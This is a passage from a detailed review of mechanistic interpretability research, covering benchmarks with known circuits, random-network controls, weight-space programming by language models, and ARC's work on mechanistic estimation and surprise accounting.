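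### Testing for a shared explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without first working out what that explanation is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this, they create variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then check whether two variants of the same network resemble each other more than they resemble the other network. They measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's.

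If the two networks share an explanation, the variants should be closer to each other in only about half of the comparisons, which gives a score, called congruity, close to 1. If the variants are always closer to each other, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

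The researchers also applied the method to the GPT-2 and Pythia language models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this.

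The method requires someone to first find the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that matter. Its theory assumes that a small change in the circuit causes only a small change in the activations, and that the two networks' outputs are similar. Its guarantees are weak when the explanation is very general. At the extreme, "it computes the right answer" fits every network that solves the task, so activations provide no evidence about whether two networks share it.

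### Several true descriptions

Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence only relative to a chosen level of detail. This explains part of the disagreement about modular addition, because two networks can share the approximate remainder algorithm and still differ in how their logits depend on a − b.

Explanatory pluralism is the view in philosophy of science that a complex system can have several correct explanations that serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. Méloux and colleagues accept this view but designed their experiments to exclude such harmless cases. The explanations they compare have the same purpose and level of detail, but they assign different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places.

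One response they discuss is to stop asking for a unique explanation and judge each by its use, such as whether it lets someone predict or control the network. This is reasonable if control is the goal, but it gives up the intermediate claim. Another is to require an explanation to account for every component and justify the ones it leaves out. They also consider that the evidence may never single out one explanation, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

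Closed-form models predict numbers, which often makes them easier to separate. The trace formula and Wu and colleagues' formula agree on every answer in S₃, but only one gives all three swaps the same logit, so a single run of a trained network could be enough to tell them apart.

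## Testing the checks on networks whose mechanism is known

When two explanations of a trained network pass the same checks, it is hard to tell whether the checks are too lenient or both explanations are right, because nobody knows for certain how the network works. One way around this is to start from a closed-form model instead of a trained network. Researchers choose an algorithm, build a network that carries it out, and then test whether an interpretability method recovers the algorithm and whether a check rejects a wrong account of it.

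### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language that contains only operations a transformer can perform. Operations that change the value at each position separately become MLPs, and operations that select positions and average the values there become attention heads.

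One of the example programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Set is_x to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Set frac_prevs to the average of is_x over the selected positions.

Tracr draws a graph of these operations and lists the values each one can produce. It converts each operation into an MLP or an attention head, arranges these parts in layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable, and writes out the weights. In this example the stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. After a marker that starts every sequence, the input x, a, c, x gives these values:

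| Quantity | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each selected position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| frac_prevs, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. They are there only because every layer of the architecture needs both parts.

The weight claim is true of a compiled network by construction, but compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping directions. A method that inspects one dimension at a time could therefore succeed on a compiled network and fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

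They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The program above still worked with six dimensions. A program for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones (1 would mean that they point the same way). The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position, so training the matrix had apparently changed the known mechanism.

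### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted the networks in *InterpBench* to have realistic weights and a known mechanism. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable of an algorithm to a part of the network. During training, the procedure patches that part, changes the variable in the same way, and penalises any difference between the network's output and the algorithm's.

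This allows other parts of the network to interfere. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and one unit should compute all of it. Two extra units could add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so patching the main unit always gives the result the algorithm predicts. But if x = 1 and a researcher patches in the first extra unit's value from a run with x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5.

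The trained networks had this problem in practice. Their interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, yet patching parts outside the intended circuit often changed the output. An account can therefore score perfectly on this common check while leaving out parts the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues added a second training penalty, which applies when patching a part with no assigned variable changes the output. With this stricter training they produced 86 networks, 85 from Tracr programs and one with a simplified circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

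The known answer still depends on the type of intervention. Parts outside the circuit had an effect under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### Which methods find the known circuit

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. They scored each method by how often it ranked a true connection above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat three of the others, including subnetwork probing. Earlier tests on circuits that people had found by hand had shown no clear difference between those two methods. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients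 over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The strict training had left the networks with very small gradients, so the benchmark may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

A larger comparison followed in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe in *MIB*. It includes one network with a known circuit for the name task. For GPT-2 small and other language models, whose true circuits nobody knows, it measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. Here are some of the results for the name task:

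| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching came first on GPT-2 and last on the known circuit, where it ranked true connections below false ones in 72% of comparisons. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several. The known-circuit column comes from a single network, and random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the smaller differences mean little. Even so, a good behavioural score evidently doesn't guarantee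 that a method can find the right connections.

The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In the language model Gemma-2, distributed alignment search, which learns directions that behave like the variable, matched the proposed algorithm in 76% of patches on school science questions. Selecting individual neurons gave 63%, and features from sparse autoencoders gave 54%. Alignment search reached at most 65% for the carried digit in two-digit addition. Either the method missed the variable or the models don't carry digits that way. The benchmark can't show which, because the algorithm is only a hypothesis.

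*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods improved circuit finding, and using nonlinear translations brought large gains in locating variables. The gains from nonlinear translations are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues had shown that flexible nonlinear translations can match an algorithm even to a random network.

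### Controls with no learned mechanism to find

A random network provides the opposite test. It has learned nothing, so a method that reports learned structure in it must be wrong. Probes can fail this test, as with the untrained digit transformers, and so can popular scores for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. A language model then describes each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

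In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, both versions got similar automated interpretability scores. Random layers still receive real text and respond to the same word in similar ways each time, so a feature can be easy to describe because it is active only on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". When the team gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, the scores fell to near chance.

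A different measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate trained from random networks. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but stayed specific to one or a few in random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture learned features in trained models, but a high average score does not show that they have.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The team then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping key parts of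 the autoencoders at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

The closed-form model of modular addition does better on this kind of control, since Swaroop's extraction gave only chance accuracy on random weights.

### Networks that language models write

In autumn 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a working network without training it or running any code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments. In the replication, Astra's three networks for a miniature version of the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 for the MIT network. Only 815 of the MIT network's 20,486 weights are nonzero.

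Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate Astra's Breakout network into Python. The two models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both concluded that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there, which matched Astra's own description of the design. Both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 test states. The translations also matched the moves of two much weaker networks, which scored 14 and 1, in every state tested. This is good evidence that the translations are faithful, because a program that merely played well would not make the weak networks' mistakes.

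This approach works best when a program for the task already exists. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for matching each image to an average digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise a network's weights over 30 to 50 rounds but did not allow any training. With Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The networks did better than always giving the most common answer on three of four language tasks, but not on paraphrase detection.

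The network for the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). For 12 and 18, this gives (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and finally (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Each repetition uses three ReLU units. Three are enough because |A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) and min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B), and the third unit can carry A.

To test whether people could understand the networks, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the network from the description. Every rebuilt algorithmic network was 100% accurate, but Opus can solve these tasks without a description, so network size is more informative than accuracy. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for networks built without a description. This shows that the descriptions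 conveyed a great deal about the design, though comparing activations would test the mechanism more directly.

These networks have the same drawback as Tracr's when used to test interpretability methods. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, another 2026 paper, rebuilt 21 of the 24 networks that Mehta and colleagues had released for language tasks and found that 99% of the parameters were exactly zero. Most of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

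### Can a language model read trained weights?

Trained networks are harder to read. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Opus the weights of four game-playing networks, three times each, and both models named the right game every time. When the weights were shuffled, both did no better than chance, so their correct answers had come from the weights. On three new games, Astra worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what. A person can also see the layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

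Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools. With 90% confidence, Opus correctly named the dataset as CIFAR-10, which contains four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Opus found the two groups at their new positions but still assigned the class names in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and called the output for trees "frog".

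Opus evidently read some structure from the weights and filled in the meaning from memory. But most of Ahmed's conditions had only one run, and following about 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The complete translation of Astra's network benefited from both sparse weights and access to Python, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

### A puzzle with every weight published

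Puzzles test human readers in a similar way. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence. The organisers know the task, but the network learned its mechanism in training, so a solver's account of that mechanism still needs checking. By contrast, *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle network that the trading firm Jane Street built by hand and published with all its weights. The network outputs 0 for almost every text, and solvers had to find out what it does.

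A student named Alex began with the last two layers. For each of 16 bytes v, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 if v equals a stored number x and 0 for any other whole number. Adding the 16 results and subtracting 15 gives a positive output only if all the bytes match.

The rest was too complicated to trace by hand. Alex merged redundant units, which cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but automatic solvers still could not find an input that worked. However, the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but designed to be hard to reverse. Alex compared the network's activations with several common hash functions, and MD5 matched.

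The network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters, so MD5 did not describe it completely. Alex matched its neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the text's length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should become the bytes 128 and 1, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384 and 0. Jane Street had built the network by hand but had not known about this bug, so its own account of the mechanism was wrong for some inputs.

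Even after understanding the mechanism, Alex did not know which text would produce the stored hash, because MD5 is hard to reverse even for someone who knows every step. Alex had to guess texts and compute their hashes, which was feasible only because Jane Street had chosen two ordinary English words and left hints that it had. Alex had already tried combinations of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer word list gave the answer.

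## Measuring how much of a network the explanation covers

When a researcher has explained five of a network's sixteen neurons, it is hard to say how much of the network they understand. In the Jane Street puzzle, the solver could stop at MD5 because it accounted for nearly everything the network did. Trained networks rarely have such a clear end point. For them, ARC proposes the standard that an explanation of why a network performs well should let a researcher estimate its performance from the weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate.

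### Competing with random sampling

A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, whereas a sampling estimate generalises from individual runs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and offers a rule of thumb instead, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour you have seen. The rule also applies to parts of a network. If the activations of two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a researcher has to derive that correlation from the weights before using it in the estimate.

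Mechanistic estimates can be very inaccurate. For a network that picks one of ten positions, a researcher could estimate an accuracy of 10% without analysing the network at all. ARC therefore grades estimates, usually by their squared error for a given amount of computation, and compares them with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is a, estimating it from N random inputs gives an average squared error of a(1 − a)/N. When a is 95.3%, the typical error is 2.1 percentage points with 100 inputs and 0.2 with 10,000. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least as accurate with the same number of operations. It could be close to one network's accuracy by luck, so ARC averages the error over networks trained from different seeds or, to save computation, over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

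Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind this measure. The conjecture is roughly that some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable "advice" about the network's structure.

Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate can err in either direction. A proof has to assume the worst about small errors, while a mechanistic estimate treats them as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a pattern. Similar reasoning suggests that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports such an estimate for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. The estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds did.

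### Counting surprise in bits

The same post introduces ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a network's performance remains once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the checks that had to succeed for the explanation to work. A yes-or-no check adds 1 bit, and a match to within 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11. The second term measures how unlikely the performance would still be by chance.

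ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each of these outputs is a coin flip that happened to come up TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and lowers the remaining surprise to 256·log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits. The other rows add further observations:

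| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

When all the patterns are considered, one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the circuit has the form "A or not A", which is always true. The 15 bits of observation in the third row helped very little on their own, but they made the last step possible.

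ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Under this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### The network with 10 parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which update their hidden activations h with each number x by the rule

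h_new = ReLU(A·h + w·x),

starting from h = 0. After the last number, the logits are C·h, one for each position. The tables A, w and C contain all the parameters. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

In the smallest network, the list has two numbers and there are two hidden units. ARC's analysis led to handcrafted weights that solve the task perfectly:

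- w = (1, −1)
- A has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)
- C has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

For the list (3, 1), the first step gives ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). In the second step, A·h is (−3, 3) and w·x is (1, −1). They add up to (−2, 2), and the ReLU leaves (0, 2). The logits are 0 − 2 = −2 for the first position and 0 + 2 = 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 1.

For any list (a, b), the first step stores a in one unit if a is positive and in the other if a is negative, so the ReLU doesn't erase its sign. The two units end up as ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), the same pair that the simplest network uses to compare two numbers. The logits are b − a and a − b, so the network always picks the smaller number.

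The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but different sizes. They divide the plane of all pairs (a, b) into six regions. Within each region, the second logit minus the first is p·a − q·b, where p and q are positive and differ from region to region. In four regions, only one hidden unit is active at the end. Each of these regions lies entirely on one side of the line a = b, and the network's answer there is always right. The line passes through the other two regions, so the answer near it depends on how closely p and q agree. In those two regions, they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

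That is enough to calculate the error rate. The network switches its answer along the line p·a = q·b, whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, a line's angle in radians changes by half as much as its slope, so the network's line is tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian from the true one. The network is wrong in the two wedges between these lines, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

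The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of p and q is larger in the 4 regions away from the line | 4 |
| Agreement of p and q to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the 2 regions on the line | 22 |

The calculation is essentially exact, so it leaves almost no surprise. ARC argues that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

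The weak point is that nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training supplied. The size of the weights sets only a loose upper limit of 320 bits, at 32 bits per parameter. The count also depends on how one sets out the argument. In each region with one active unit, the ratio p/q is the size of one entry of A, and the first 14 checks already cover whether that exceeds 1. The 4 bits in the second row therefore look redundant, and 36 bits might be enough. Such differences don't matter here, but they would make it hard to rank two explanations with similar totals.

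### The network with 32 parameters

Checking every region separately is already unattractive for the network with three numbers and four hidden units. Each unit is either on or off at each step, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns in the smallest network, 2¹² = 4,096 in this one and 2¹⁶⁰ in the largest that ARC discusses. Many patterns never occur, but the growth is exponential, and every region adds to the computation and the surprise.

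ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. In the handcrafted two-unit network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the hidden units and reverses the logits, so (3, 1) gives (−2, 2) and (−3, −1) gives (2, −2). After checking one region, there is no need to check the opposite one. In a trained network the two halves match only roughly, so treating them as identical introduces some error. For the 32-parameter network, ARC made two estimates that exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less sure.

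The analysis again led to a handcrafted network, which has an accuracy of 99.99%, compared with 98.5% for the trained network. In 10,000 lists, the handcrafted network makes about 1 mistake and the trained network about 150, so the handcrafted network can reproduce at most about 1 in 150 of the trained network's mistakes. Its accuracy also overestimates the trained network's by about 1.5 percentage points. Testing the trained network on about 67 random lists would estimate its accuracy equally well. The handcrafted weights show that the design works, but understanding the trained network's failures requires analyzing its own weights.

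### Running maxima in the network with 432 parameters

The next network reads ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its neurons have weights simple enough to read. After rescaling and rounding, they follow these rules, where n₂ stands for the activation of neuron 2 at the previous step, and so on:

- neuron 2: ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- neuron 4: ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
- neuron 6: ReLU(n₂ − x)
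- neuron 7: ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
- neuron 1: ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number was negative. Suppose this sum is M and the next number is x. Neuron 2 becomes M and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), so the new sum is M + ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M). This is the top-up formula, applied once per step. Since the sum starts at 0, it is right at every later step.

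Here are the five neurons on a list that begins 2, 5, 7, 3:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number and the latest one, 7 − 3 = 4. Neuron 6 holds the same gap with the previous number, 7, left out, which gives 5 − 3 = 2. It relies on neuron 2, which runs one step behind and has not yet taken in the 7. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5 that came before the 7, so the largest number is still 7 and the gap is 4.

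The leave-one-out maxima identify the largest and second-largest numbers. For example, leaving out 2, 5, 7 and 3 in turn gives maxima of 7, 7, 5 and 7. Only the third maximum differs, so the third number is the largest, and the second-largest is 5. ARC extended the idea to a handcrafted network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

This network needs 22 hidden neurons, which raises the parameter count from 432 to 726, so it cannot be a neuron-by-neuron copy of the trained one. ARC found no counterpart in it for most of the trained neurons. Most of the 11 neurons outside the analysis have denser connections, which nobody has reduced to simple rules. Even the rules for the five neurons above round the trained weights, and the resulting errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. ARC has not worked out how these errors affect the answers.

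The 99% figure is also a poor estimate of 95.3%. Sampling about 33 lists gives an equally close estimate and takes roughly 95,000 multiplications. ARC has set a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

### What readers found

Several readers of ARC's post took up the network. One found a formula for what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step:

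a·M + b·max(S, 0),

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. The formula fits with an R² of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

Even a fit this good doesn't give an accuracy estimate. Whether an answer is right depends on which of ten logits is highest, and that can't be determined from the formula alone. The coefficients came from observed activations, and the reader could only partly trace them back to the weights. The analysis also left out most of the other neurons and how the network stores the position of the second-largest number.

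Another reader studied the whole network and found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers evidently cause the mistakes. Removing almost any neuron did serious damage. The network seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. One of ARC's researchers asked whether this could become an accuracy estimate, using correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed ones. The reader then worked out which ReLUs are active for each order and spacing of the two numbers. Once the active ReLUs are fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear. This seems promising because it replaces an enormous number of regions with a short list of cases. But it leaves out the smaller numbers that cause the mistakes, and the reader did not arrive at an estimate.

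No solution to the challenge appears to have been published by early December 2026. In late May, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described estimation for trained networks as difficult even for tiny models.

### A method that beats sampling on wide random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a particular ReLU network with random normal weights and estimate its average output over random normal inputs. Their method works from the weights, passing a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer.

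For example, if a unit has weights 3 and 4, its preactivation is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of its ReLU output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99, so we can calculate its average activation without running it. A second unit with weights 4 and −3 has the same average and is independent of the first. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU of the difference between the two outputs. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.13. If it were normal, the average output would be 1.65, but the true value is 1.41. The normal approximation is inaccurate because the difference is exactly 0 whenever both units are off, which happens a quarter of the time.

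Cumulants describe this kind of mismatch. The first-order cumulants of a set of activations are their means, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from normal. In the example, the third-order cumulant of the difference is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth moves the estimate from 1.65 to 1.56. In a wide layer, each unit adds up hundreds of terms instead of two, so the sums are much closer to normal and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

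For networks of a fixed depth and width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The best version of the new method needs time proportional to n/ε², so it is n times faster. The theorem holds on average over random weights, at sufficiently large widths, and only if ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

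In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times better, and with eight they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

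The method's advantage over sampling is clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a unit's preactivation exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695, but the new method had a relative error of under 30% even at about 1 in 570,000. ARC cares most about this application because the catastrophic failures it wants to predict in AI systems may never appear in a sample.

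### The public contest

In late May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest on the same problem, starting with a warm-up round. The organisers allowed any method, including sampling, and scored entries on accuracy within a fixed computing budget. They ranked the final entries on newly generated networks, so that nobody could win by tuning a method to the public ones.

In the first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The strongest samplers spread their inputs very evenly over all directions instead of drawing them at random. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, describes how one team tested the limits of a formula-based method by giving it the true means and covariances at every layer.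 Even then, it would have come only about fifth, so poor implementation was not the only problem.

Whether formulas beat sampling depends on the network's width and depth. In a separate account, jamesrahenry compared the two approaches on networks of several sizes. Formulas stopped beating sampling at a depth of about 24 layers for width 64, but only beyond 48 layers for width 1,024. The first-phase networks were almost exactly at the crossover.

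For the second phase, the organisers therefore made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Formulas did far better on these networks. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports an entry that ranked around tenth on the provisional public scores in September. Adding third-order cumulants and a compressed version of the fourth-order ones to the covariances lowered the squared error from 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. By the contest's measure, which also rewards using less computation, the entry was about 200 times better than pure sampling. This is good support for the claim that formulas beat sampling at large widths, although the figures come from one participant and not from the final ranking.

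### Why trained networks are harder

Success on random networks does not carry over to trained ones, because the method relies on randomness. It starts from normal distributions and tracks the lowest-order departures from them. Training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the method cannot identify which. The five neurons above show how specific learned structure can be. In the rule for neuron 1, n₂ + n₄ − n₇ always equals the previous number in the list, because the running maximum cancels. Random weights would almost never produce such a cancellation.

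The network's size is a second obstacle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error shrinks roughly like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulants. For four layers of width 256, L/n is about 0.016, so each extra order would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 64. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and runs for ten steps, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.6. The method would therefore suit it poorly even if its weights were random.

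The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan resembles a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still only a research plan, would update the estimate each time training changes the weights, using advice that identifies the new structure. One idea is to describe the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC says this doesn't quite work as stated. A first attempt to train a small network on mechanistic estimates succeeded, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suspect that the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

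### Is predicting a loss the same as understanding?

One can predict a network's performance very well without understanding the network. In the contest, two teams independently found that multiplying a formula's answers by about 0.992 made them three times better, and jamesrahenry reports that nobody can derive the number. The constant greatly reduces squared error, but it explains nothing until someone finds out where it comes from.

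ARC excludes such tricks by requiring estimates to be mechanistic, but "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Its researchers tried to replace the word with a property that a computer could test. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by enough to keep its cumulative squared error finite. Sampling's cumulative squared error is infinite, because its squared error with N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample makes their main conjecture very likely false.

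The test would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which sample evenly spread inputs, often pass it even though they only observe outputs. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not disprove, but they now lack a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic".

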